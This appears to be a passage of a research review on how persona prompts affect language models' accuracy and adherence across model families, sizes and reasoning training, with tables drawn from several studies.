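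*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* reported that, across four model families, a personality almost always shifted performance in the same direction on instruction-following and on one set of reasoning problems. On graduate-level science questions, agreement fell to about 75%. However, the researchers created the personalities by changing the activity of particular neurons, so their result does not show that a persona prompt would have the same effect in all four families. This difference in method may also explain why they found that a personality improved instruction-following, while Ji and colleagues, who used prompts, found that it made it worse.

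Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong about people. Zhou and colleagues compared the answers models gave under demographic personas with real answers to American surveys. The models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

### What is known about commercial models

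The most direct comparison of recent commercial models is in *MatrAIx*, a paper on a system for testing products on simulated customers. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave the same personas to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight tasks, such as choosing a subscription or reacting to a price rise. They then grouped the personas, for example by age or company size, and checked whether each pair of models ranked the groups in a similar order.

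The rankings were positively related in 14 of 22 comparisons, with a median correlation of 0.29. Two of the 14 are unusable because in one task GPT-5.5 mostly received different personas than the other models did. That leaves 12 of 20, barely better than chance. But in most tasks the groups did not differ significantly in any of the models, so there may have been no persona effect to compare across models.

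The clearest exception was whether customers would go on using an AI assistant after it had failed. All three models put four levels of trust in the same order, and the differences were significant in each. Three random orderings of four groups would match with a probability of (1/24)², or about 0.0017. But the share of personas who would stop using the assistant was 14.5% in Opus, 18.5% in GPT-5.5 and 71.9% in Haiku. A company that used only one of these models could learn which customers are most likely to leave but badly misjudge how many would.

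Li and colleagues also tested adherence to ten instructions about style. Opus 4.8 followed them in 91.5% of 400 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 79.2%. The gap was smaller for instructions about code, such as how many comments to write, than for instructions about manner. GPT-5.6 Sol was never long-winded in the 20 trials that called for it. Opus was also the judge and may have favoured its own style, but that bias would not easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every trial for one trait.

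One recent study, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), tested rewording in a commercial model. The researchers asked for advice about personal relationships and had the model either answer in English as, say, a native Korean speaker, or answer in Korean, which they then translated. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the persona generally produced more positive wording but less concrete advice. When the researchers reworded the persona for Claude Opus 4.6 and a Gemma 4 model, 14 of 17 differences in language kept their direction, but their sizes depended on the wording. The small open models showed the same pattern, although this study compared the persona answers with answers written in another language, not with a no-persona baseline.

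### A test that would settle it

Only the companies that make GPT, Claude and Gemini can measure how training changed persona effects in these models, because outsiders cannot use the base models. The companies could publish their measurements without releasing those models. But customers mainly need to know whether an effect found in one finished model predicts the effect in another, and researchers can test that without any base model. They would give all three model families the same personas and questions, in at least two wordings, and also ask the questions with no persona. For each pair of models, they would use some of the questions to fit a single multiplier that predicts one model's persona effects from the other's, then test its predictions on the remaining questions.

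Where a service does not reveal probabilities, researchers would have to ask each question many times and count the answers. In the invented example, one persona effect led to answer A 73% of the time and another led to it 60% of the time. With 100 repeats of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.73 × 0.27/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.066

so the gap of 13 points is only about twice the standard error. Using many questions would reduce the number of repeats needed for each. Counting would work badly for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Costa and colleagues found almost always repeats its answer, because a count of 100 out of 100 hides how close the model was to changing its mind. Rating scales with more than two options would help with such models.

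The scores from the small open models are a baseline for judging the result. If one commercial model's effects predicted another's with a score of 0.70 to 0.82, switching models would be no riskier than rewriting the prompt. If the score were near 0.47, a result from GPT would be a reasonable first guess about Claude, but anyone who depends on the persona would still have to test it on Claude.

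## Whether larger models respond more strongly

Model size, meaning the number of parameters, is an obvious candidate for explaining why the same persona affects one model much more than another. But researchers use "sensitivity" for two different quantities. One is adherence to the assigned persona. The other is disturbance, or how much the persona changes the model's performance on tasks where it shouldn't matter. A larger model might be a more convincing pirate and also better at keeping the pirate from spoiling its arithmetic. It would then be more sensitive in one sense and less sensitive in the other. (Whether personas fade more slowly in larger models during a conversation is a separate matter.)

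Adherence mostly grows with size when researchers compare models from one family, but they have found no consistent trend in disturbance.

### Political personas

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of how closely models of different sizes follow personas. The researchers gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion. Respondents rate 62 propositions on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test places them on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The models answered with no persona, as a centrist, and as someone from each of the four corners, such as the authoritarian left.

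For each model and persona, the researchers drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and persona wording. They balanced the answer formats so that a model that guessed or always picked the first option would end up at the centre.

Answers differed more between personas in larger models. In the smallest Gemma model, about half the answers fell on the persona's side with every persona, which is what guessing would produce. The model still chose one of the two "strongly" options about 80% of the time, so its answers were not moderate. By contrast, Gemma 3 12B's score moved across most of the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. It was −2.73 without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

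Debevc and colleagues used 50% as the baseline for the share of answers on the persona's side. The share without a persona is a better baseline, because the larger models already lean towards the libertarian left. Gemma 3 27B gave right-leaning answers to 29% of the economic propositions without a persona and to 85% as a right-wing libertarian, a change of 56 percentage points. The table shows this change for four combinations of persona and axis, calculated from the study's figures.

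| Persona and axis | Gemma 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Qwen 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian right, economic | 0 | 9 | 42 | 56 | 11 | 24 | 27 | 43 |
| Authoritarian right, social | 0 | 10 | 41 | 51 | 11 | 19 | 30 | 44 |
| Authoritarian left, economic | 0 | 2 | 23 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Authoritarian left, social | 0 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 15 |

In three of the four rows, the change grows with each increase in model size in both families. If size made no difference, the changes for four models would be in increasing order one time in 24, and this would happen in both families one time in 576. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although something else that varies with size could be the cause.

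Debevc and colleagues emphasize one exception, the authoritarian left persona. With it, seven of the eight models gave authoritarian answers to half or fewer of the social propositions, which the researchers describe as a failure to move in the intended direction. However, the models did give more authoritarian answers than they had at baseline. Qwen 3 32B gave them 31% of the time without the persona and 46% with it, so the persona had the intended effect but did not outweigh the model's default lean. The centrist persona barely changed this share, which suggests that the shift came from the authoritarian persona in particular.

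A search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the models' explanations, so refusals do not explain the weak result. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. An authoritarian socialist might well say that, but the test scores it as a libertarian answer. Some of the apparent failure to follow the persona may therefore come from the questionnaire.

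Larger models also responded more to longer descriptions. A few sentences on the persona's principles moved these models further towards the ends of the economic axis than a short label did, but the extra detail made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A developer who writes a detailed character description for a very small model may be wasting effort.

Although the models adhered to the political personas on a questionnaire, the personas changed the same models' predictions only modestly when they had to detect hate speech.

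*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same political test and also found that personas spread more widely in larger open-weight models. Larger models generally responded more to explicit ideological cues too, though this did not hold for every model or on both axes. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction and usually had larger effects than left-libertarian cues. One would expect this if these models also started on the libertarian left, with more room to move the other way. The link with size was less clear in a check with different prompts.

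### Simulated readers of web pages

Shin (2026), in *Persona Lenses*, tested adherence in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model received a screenshot of a web page with numbered elements and a persona described by about 22 attributes. It then listed the elements this person would look at and for how long. Each persona had two versions that differed in one interest, such as "Passionate about Sports" and "Averse about Sports". The persona effect is the difference between the two versions in the share of viewing time spent on the sports section.

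Shin also copied the pages and removed the topic names. The section heading "Sports" became "Latest", for example, while the headlines and photographs stayed the same. The table shows the persona effect in percentage points, first with the topic names and then without them.

| Model | Sports | Fashion | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 7.6 → −0.1 | 5.0 → 0.6 | 1.9 → −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19.1 → 9.2 | 11.0 → 5.2 | 18.2 → 11.3 |
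| Qwen3-VL 32B | 29.6 → 7.3 | 20.1 → 6.3 | 30.9 → 8.8 |

With topic names, the effect was about four times as large in the 32B model as in the 4B model for sports and fashion, and about 16 times as large for finance. Removing the topic names reduced the 32B model's effect by about 70%. Much of the larger model's advantage seems to come from matching the word "Sports" in the persona to the same word on the page. Such matching is still a way of using the persona, but it would help less on a page with less clearly labeled sections.

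The remaining effect in the 32B model was still larger than in the 4B model for all three interests, but smaller than in the 9B model for sports and finance. The 9B model belongs to a newer generation, so better training may have mattered more than an extra 23 billion parameters.

Changing the prompt could also make up for a model's small size. When Shin had the 4B model first write a note on what the persona would look at, its sports effect rose by 28.8 points, to at least that of the 32B model without a note. The small model could evidently produce the difference, but only did so when the prompt made it spell out the persona's preferences. However, the notes also made attributes such as a liking for knitting affect where the model looked on unrelated pages.

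Adding 278 more attributes to the profile cut the sports effect roughly in half in both models, from 6.9 to 3.4 points in the 4B model and from 30.6 to 16.7 points in the 32B model.

These figures measure how strongly the models distinguish two personas, not how realistically. Shin had no eye-tracking data from people with known interests to compare them with.

### Moral judgments in commercial models

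The trend is much weaker in the moral questionnaire that Costa and colleagues gave to 15 models. Because several developers do not publish parameter counts, the researchers ranked the models by size within each of seven series, so GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini and the full GPT-4.1 had ranks 0, 1 and 2. Susceptibility, the spread between personas, rose by an average of 0.056 points with each step up in rank (standard error 0.035). That is about 5% to 8% of a model's susceptibility, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.15).

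The ranking is crude because it treats every step as equal, although the jump from one model to the next may be much bigger in one series than in another. One of the seven series, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, consists of successive versions rather than different sizes. The result is compatible with either a modest increase in adherence or none. Costa and colleagues found no effect of size on repeatability.

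### Accuracy in older open-weight models

Early evidence gives little reason to expect that personas affect accuracy more in larger models. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on models including Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that sensitivity to personas did not grow with size. None of the roles significantly changed the accuracy of the 7B or the 72B model.

More of the roles lowered accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, and the researchers mention a possible scaling effect. But this compares only two models, and the larger one would have more harmful roles about half the time even if size had no effect.

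Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested three sizes of model in each of three families and estimated the effect of size separately for each of their measures. Larger models gained more from expert personas written for the question, though perhaps only because they make better use of the hints such personas can contain. Their accuracy also rose more consistently as the expert's field got closer to that of the question. Size had no significant effect on the gain from fixed labels such as "an expert in math", or on the harm from irrelevant names and favourite colours. The worst colour changed accuracy about four times as often in Llama 3.1 70B as in Qwen2.5 3B, so a large model can be much more sensitive to an irrelevant detail than a small one.

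A persona's education was linked to its accuracy in 51% to 88% of tasks in the largest Llama and Gemma models, but mostly not in the smaller ones. A model that faithfully plays someone with only a primary school education has to get more answers wrong, so the same drop in accuracy can count as both adherence and disturbance.

Size helped most clearly in correcting the problem. The researchers told models to ignore irrelevant details, had them answer without a persona and then revise the answer in their role, and combined the two methods. Across all nine models, these measures did not reduce the harm from names and colours, and they made expert personas less useful. In the two largest, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they reduced the harm without making expert personas less useful. However, revising a first answer also made these two models respond less to details that should have mattered,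 such as education. Someone who uses a smaller model would do better to leave irrelevant details out of the persona than to add a warning about them.

### One family from 4 to 397 billion parameters

Ji and colleagues compared four Qwen3.5 models, the widest range of sizes within one family. The table shows how often each model met every explicit constraint, such as a word limit, and how much a persona raised the expert depth of its answers, as a percentage of the scale. The last column shows how far the answers reflected the assigned role's perspective, scored from 0 to 100.

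| Qwen3.5 model | Met every constraint, without → with persona | Loss in points | Gain in expert depth | Reflecting the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 24.5 | 19.8 | 71.4 |
| 9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 27.0 | 18.5 | 76.1 |
| 35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 27.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 |
| 397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 28.9 | 19.3 | 80.3 |

The gain in depth was almost the same at every size, although the largest model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The score for reflecting the role rose by nine points, consistent with other evidence that larger models adhere more closely to personas. However, the largest Qwen3.5 model also judged the answers and may have favoured its own.

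The drop in instruction following grew from 24.5 to 28.9 points. With about 1,340 pairs of conversations per model, this increase is only about twice its standard error. With a persona, the largest model still met the constraints more often than the others did. Its score without a persona was also higher, so it had more room to drop.

Whether the persona affects the larger model more depends on how one measures the loss. With the persona, the 4B model succeeded 32% less often and the 397B model 34% less often. But the 4B model's failure rate rose by a factor of 2.1 (from 23.1% to 47.6%), and the 397B model's by a factor of 2.9 (from 15.5% to 44.4%). The increase in failures matters more to a company that chose a large model because it rarely breaks a required format.

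### Changing activations instead of prompts

Two studies from 2026 suggest that larger models are harder to disturb. But both studies changed the models' activations directly and did not test persona prompts, so the evidence is indirect.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* measures the effects of inducing personality traits in five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect on reasoning and school mathematics was largest in the 7B model and fell sharply in the 14B model. The effect on instruction following stayed large at every size.

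The rise up to 7B is partly due to the smallest model's low starting accuracy. It solved only 14.1% of the mathematics problems to begin with, so it could lose at most 14.1 points, whereas the 7B model solved 81.6%. Starting accuracy does not explain the drop at 14B, because that model started even higher, at 89.6%.

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used a similar method on short answers to school questions. They added a pattern of activations for a trait such as humour, or subtracted it to produce the opposite. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards the traits changed the average grade by 0.172 in Qwen3 4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3 32B. Counting both directions, 13 of 14 changes were significant in the small model and none in the large one.

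Much of this was damage to the answers rather than a change in personality. In the 4B model, answer quality fell whether the steering made answers more humorous or more serious. The researchers also multiplied the patterns by the same number in every model, which may have steered the larger model less strongly. The third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, fell between the two Qwen models on answer quality. But when the steered models graded answers, its grades shifted about six times as much as theirs, so size alone cannot explain the differences.

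These results are compatible with larger models following persona prompts more closely. A model has to interpret a persona prompt, which a larger model may do better. Changing the activations directly skips this interpretation, and a larger model may be better at compensating for the change.

### Why size is hard to isolate

The models in all these comparisons differ in more than size. A developer may train the larger models in a family on more text, or use distillation to make the smaller ones. Debevc and colleagues therefore describe their result as a pattern in the models they tested, not a general scaling law.

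Training can make a large difference between models of similar size. Among the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Zhou and colleagues tested, persona effects were nearly four times as large in one as in another. Training can also outweigh a large difference in size. In Ji and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B scored 46.7 for reflecting the assigned role, while Qwen3.5 4B, a newer model about a seventeenth of the size, scored 71.4.

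A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. The two differ for the two largest Qwen3.5 models, which are mixture-of-experts models and use only some of their parameters for each token. The 35B model uses about 3 billion at a time and the 397B model about 17 billion. The 35B model is therefore the second largest of the four by total parameters but the smallest by the number in use.

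For most commercial models, outsiders don't know the parameter count. Shin measured persona effects for fashion of 55.5 points in GPT-6.1 Terra and 26.6 in GPT-6 Luna, compared with 36.6 in the 32B Qwen model on the same pages. Without the counts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether size contributes to the difference. A name such as "Mini" shows a model's place in its series, but not how its size compares with that of another company's model.

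Larger models are also better at most tasks, which complicates the comparison. A small model may give similar answers under opposite political personas because it ignores the personas, or because it doesn't understand the propositions well enough to answer consistently under any persona. The second explanation appears to fit the smallest Gemma model, since its answers were no better than guesses in any condition.

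To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same text in the same order, then give them all the same post-training. Repeating this with a second kind of post-training would show whether size or post-training matters more. Each size would also need several training runs, because two models trained the same way can still differ by chance.

Researchers would then test every model with the same personas and without one, measuring adherence and accuracy separately. For adherence, they would use only questions that the smallest model already answers consistently without a persona. If the effect still grew with model size on those questions, larger models would be responding more strongly to the persona itself. If it no longer grew, the earlier growth would have come mainly from small models' difficulty with the questions.

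## How reasoning-tuned models differ from chat models

Training can matter more than model size, and the biggest recent change in training has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, regardless of how it sounds along the way. This might make accuracy steadier across personas, because a model that has learned to find the right answer should find it whether it is playing a carpenter or a professor. It might also weaken adherence to the persona, because sounding like a carpenter earns no reward.

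Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue for both halves of this claim in *PerMix-RLVR*. Their data only partly support it, and tests that switch reasoning on and off in current models contradict some of it.

### The worst persona divided by the best

Oh and colleagues gave mathematics problems to twelve open-weight models under 16 personas. These were science and technology experts, people with different levels of education, people with different traits (including "dumb"), and people with jobs such as carpenter or lawyer. The researchers ran each persona five times and calculated a persona stability score:

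PSS = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

A model that does equally well with every persona scores 1. The table shows the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 harder problems.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.97 | 0.75 |
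| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The Qwen3 models are the steadiest on MATH500, especially at small sizes. The researchers suggest that RLVR is the reason, since Llama's developers did not use it and Gemma's used a mixture of rewards. But the researchers also report that only the 32B model, of the five Qwen3 models, had RLVR. Qwen's developers distilled the other four from larger Qwen3 models. The small models may have gained their stability from a teacher trained with RLVR, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the other differences between Qwen and Llama. On the AIME problems, the 70B Llama model scored slightly higher than the 32B Qwen model,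 though 30 problems are too few to rank them.

The score also favours models that are good at mathematics. A five-point drop from 80% gives a ratio of 0.94, but the same drop from 45% gives 0.89. Qwen3 8B solves about 80% of MATH500 and Llama 3.1 8B about 44%, which explains some of the gap between their scores, but not most of it.

A more serious problem is that the stability score penalizes adherence. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was between 70.8% and 72.6% with 15 of the 16 personas, and 67.5% with the "dumb" persona. Without that persona, Llama's stability score would be 0.97, as high as Qwen3 32B's score with all 16. A model has to get more answers wrong to play a dumb or poorly educated persona convincingly, so part of the trade-off between stability and adherence comes from how the score is defined.

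Qwen3 32B solved only about a quarter of the AIME problems, far fewer than it can with its thinking mode on, so it was probably answering without a long reasoning stage. If so, the table compares models with different training but provides little evidence about how reasoning at length affects a persona.

### A kindergartener solving competition problems

To measure adherence to a persona, Oh and colleagues compared the MATH500 answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B gave when playing a kindergartener. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged which answer sounded more like a kindergartener's. It picked Llama's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

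This fits the claim that RLVR weakens adherence, but it is based on one persona and one pair of models, which differ in size, family and skill as well as in training. The difference in skill matters because a kindergartener would fail nearly all of these problems, and Llama fails more than half of them anyway, so a judge could easily find its muddled solutions more childlike than correct ones.

### How a reward for answers could filter out a persona

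The researchers also offer a short algebraic explanation. RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it usually subtracts a penalty, scaled by a number β, when the model moves away from its original behaviour. The best balance between reward and penalty comes from multiplying each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of every correct response is therefore multiplied by k = e^(1/β) and that of every wrong one by 1.

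Suppose the model originally succeeds with probability μ under some persona. The correct responses then have a total weight of kμ and the wrong ones 1 − μ, so the new success rate is

kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

With β = 0.5, k is e² ≈ 7.39. If the model succeeds 30% of the time with one persona and 60% with another, training changes these rates to

7.39 × 0.30 / (7.39 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76

7.39 × 0.60 / (7.39 × 0.60 + 0.40) ≈ 0.92

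and the stability score rises from 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 to 0.76/0.92 ≈ 0.83.

Training multiplies both personas' odds of success by the same k, so the better persona's odds are still 3.5 times the worse persona's. The persona effect is therefore unchanged on the log-odds scale that Zhou and colleagues used. The score rises only because both success rates are now closer to 100%. The relative gap in failure rates has widened, since the worse persona used to fail 1.75 times as often as the better one and now fails about 2.9 times as often.

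Oh and colleagues prove that under this ideal training the stability score never falls, and that it approaches 1 as β shrinks, as long as every persona succeeds at least sometimes. But the theorem covers training with personas in the prompts, so it doesn't apply to ordinary RLVR, which uses the problems alone. They expect a persona to push a model trained with ordinary RLVR into styles that its training never covered.

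The theorem also applies only to individual problems, and results averaged over a whole test can differ. Suppose one persona solves an easy problem 98% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50%, so the stability score is perfect. After the same training with β = 0.5, the first persona averages 56% and the second 88%, and the score falls to 0.64.

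A similar calculation explains why adherence might weaken. The researchers treat a persona as something that makes certain styles of answer more likely, and they assume that each style has its own success rate on a problem. Training then multiplies the probability of a style by

1 + (k − 1) × success rate

before rescaling. As an invented example, suppose a kindergartener persona leads to a childish style 80% of the time, which solves the problem in 10% of attempts, and to an ordinary style the other 20% of the time, which solves it in 60%. The multipliers are 1.64 and 4.83, so the childish style falls from 80% of answers to 58%. The reward never mentions style, but it still filters out a style that gets in the way of the answer. Oh and colleagues present this as a simplified picture, because a real model doesn't choose a style first and then reason separately.

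### One model before and after training

A controlled experiment tests the claim better than a comparison of finished models does. Oh and colleagues trained copies of one chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the set's worked solutions. The table shows results on the harder MATH500 problems and persona consistency scores from PersonaGym, a role-play test in which two other models judge whether the answers keep to the assigned identity.

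| Training | Mean accuracy | Worst and best persona | PSS | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6%, 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% | 30.3%, 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 34.0%, 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with personas in the prompts | 47.1% | 41.0%, 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| Distillation from Llama 3.1 70B | 45.7% | 35.6%, 48.0% | 0.720 | 2.72 |
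| Distillation from Qwen3 32B | 45.8% | 37.6%, 48.2% | 0.764 | 3.12 |

Plain RLVR raised the stability score only from 0.619 to 0.675. On GSM8K, where the score was already high, it rose from 0.956 to 0.959, and on easy programming problems it fell from 0.741 to 0.721. Supervised fine-tuning made accuracy on MATH500 much steadier than RLVR did, though mostly by lowering accuracy with the personas that had performed better. Distillation from a large Llama model, which had not been trained with RLVR, also improved stability more than plain RLVR did, and it raised accuracy too. RLVR may steady a model somewhat, but so do several other kinds of training, and RLVR was among the weakest in this experiment.

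The evidence on adherence is thin as well. RLVR lowered two of PersonaGym's five measures and raised three, and the average rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. Persona consistency fell from 3.19 to 3.06 with RLVR, and much further with supervised fine-tuning. The largest drop with RLVR was in how well the model's way of speaking fitted the persona (2.44 to 2.13), as expected if the filter argument is right. But the test used only 16 personas, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

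The best result came from PerMix-RLVR, which is ordinary RLVR with a randomly chosen persona added to every problem. It raised accuracy with the worst persona by 12 points over the original model and had the highest persona consistency in the table. The test personas did not appear in training, so the model had not memorized them. If this result holds up, developers do not have to choose between steady accuracy and adherence to a persona.

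All of this training was small in scale. The RLVR run was a single pass through GSM8K with answers of at most 512 tokens, while a reasoning-tuned model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. The experiment isolates the effect of the reward, but on a model that never learned to reason at length.

### Role-play tests of early reasoning models

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks, some of them in both English and Chinese. The models wrote a character's next line in some tests and answered multiple-choice questions in others, for example about why a character acted in a certain way.

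The researchers first told 17 chat models to think step by step before answering in character. This lowered scores more often than it raised them on four of the six benchmarks and helped on the other two. They then tested reasoning-tuned models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found them generally weak at role-play. Small models distilled from R1 did worse than the models they came from.

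Feng and colleagues read 50 cases per benchmark where step-by-step thinking had hurt a small Qwen model's performance, and proposed two causes. In "attention diversion", the model concentrates on the problem and neglects the role. In "style drift", the formal language of the reasoning carries over into the reply. Both are plausible, but the researchers looked only at these cases, so they could not check how often the same problems appear in good replies.

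The differences between replies can be small. In one example, someone tells models playing the pirate Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly, says that the ship is only "temporarily misplaced". With step-by-step thinking, its reply is a plan to steal the ship back, while o1-mini's reply expresses worry for the thief. The researchers prefer the first reply, but all three are plausible for the character. Two of the benchmarks score written replies by their overlap with a reference text, so a good reply that uses different words loses points.

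These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, since GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini differ in many other ways. The distilled models don't isolate it either, because DeepSeek built most of them from base or mathematics models rather than the chat versions. Missing chat training could explain their poor role-play just as well as too much reasoning.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, proposed making the reasoning itself part of the role as a remedy. They had a reasoning-tuned model think through scenes with reminders of the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, and trained Llama 3 8B on the results. They then trained the Llama model to prefer factual thinking in analytical scenes and vivid thinking in stories.

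On CharacterBench, which scores role-play on 13 measures, the average was 3.19 after training on dialogue alone, 3.57 after training on ordinary reasoning, and 3.69 after training on in-character reasoning. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on thinking in character. These results are some evidence against the view that reasoning is bad for role-play.

Tang and colleagues also varied how long the model with ordinary reasoning thought before replying. Suppressing the thinking lowered its average score from 3.57 to 3.49. Forcing it to keep thinking when it was ready to stop, by replacing the end of its thoughts with words such as "wait", lowered the average to 3.05, and the score for keeping the character's attributes straight fell from 4.14 to 2.58. Longer thinking may not do the same harm when it isn't forced.

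*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model take three steps before it replies. The model first works out what is happening in the scene and what the other speaker wants, then what the character would feel, and then what the character would try to achieve.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The PRISM study, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, also included two models distilled from R1, one based on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 7B. In the chat models, the effect depended on the task and the persona, but in the distilled models every persona raised the average MT-Bench score for reasoning, coding and science, regardless of the persona's field. Averaged over all twelve personas, the gains were about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 points out of 10.

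If a safety-monitor persona improves a model's code as much as a programmer persona does, the persona's expertise is not the cause. The researchers suggest that any long prompt triggers habits these models learned from R1's outputs, which were mostly reasoning, code and science. The mathematics scores fit this explanation poorly, since personas on average raised the Llama model's score from 6.50 to 7.15 but lowered the Qwen model's from 8.25 to 7.10. The gain in coding scores was also smaller than the margin of error.

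PRISM has a switch that turns on persona-like behaviour where it seems to help. The switch stayed off for 97.6% of requests to the distilled Llama model and 99.4% of requests to the Qwen model. When these models compared their own answers, they evidently rated few persona answers as worth copying.

With matched personas, the reasoning-tuned models' accuracy on MMLU fell from 53.1% to 50.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 34.4% for Qwen. These drops may not be reliable evidence against the claim that reasoning training steadies accuracy, because they come from the same letter-probability scoring that makes the chat models' losses doubtful. That method is even less suited to reasoning-tuned models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

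The safety monitor persona made chat models refuse more harmful requests, but it had no effect on the two distilled models. Both refused almost nothing with or without it, so there was probably too little refusal behavior for the persona to strengthen.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Changing the reasoning setting of a single model allows a fairer comparison, because its parameters stay the same. This measures the effect of reasoning before a reply but not of reasoning training, which the model has had in either setting.

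*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the fairer comparison matters. The paper studies emotional support, particularly whether a model can listen without rushing to give advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues had earlier concluded that reasoning hurts, because three reasoning models scored about two points out of ten below related chat models. For example, o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2.

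Huang and colleagues then switched thinking on and off in 11 models, using about 25 matched scenarios for each. None got significantly worse with thinking on, and three got significantly better: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5 27B by 1.51. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They withdrew their earlier conclusion. Their prompts asked for emotional support and did not assign a character, so this is only indirect evidence about personas. But Feng and colleagues' finding about o1-mini and R1 has the same weakness as the withdrawn conclusion, because it also came from comparing separate models.

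*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how faithfully models play fictional characters. Its 800 characters range from moral paragons like Jean Valjean to villains like Joffrey Baratheon. A language model graded the portrayals, deducting points for words, actions and thoughts that did not fit the character. In seven models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on did not generally improve the scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 3.02 in one mode and 3.05 in the other. The choice of character mattered far more. The average across all models fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains.

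### Imitating real people

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had models imitate 500 real respondents to a long-running German survey. Each persona contained a respondent's background and up to 728 of their earlier answers, either as raw questions and answers or as a written summary. The model then answered 183 new questions. Accuracy is how close the model's answers were to the real person's, so it measures adherence.

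Averaged over all the ways of building the persona, reasoning changed this accuracy by at most two percentage points in each of three open-weight models, but the effect varied with the model and the form of the persona. In Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, reasoning lowered accuracy at all five levels of detail when the persona was a written summary, which is closer to an ordinary persona prompt. The drops averaged 1.9 and 1.6 points, respectively. With the raw answers, reasoning raised accuracy in these models by 0.4 and 1.2 points. In Ministral 3, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points with the summary and made almost no difference with the raw answers.

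Reasoning did more to help the models tell people apart. The correlation between the models' answers and the real answers measures whether a model gives higher ratings for the people who really gave them. It rose by 0.07 in Qwen 3 and 0.04 in Gemma 4, but hardly changed in Ministral 3. Reasoning also made each answer take about 21 times as long in Qwen 3 and five times as long in Gemma 4.

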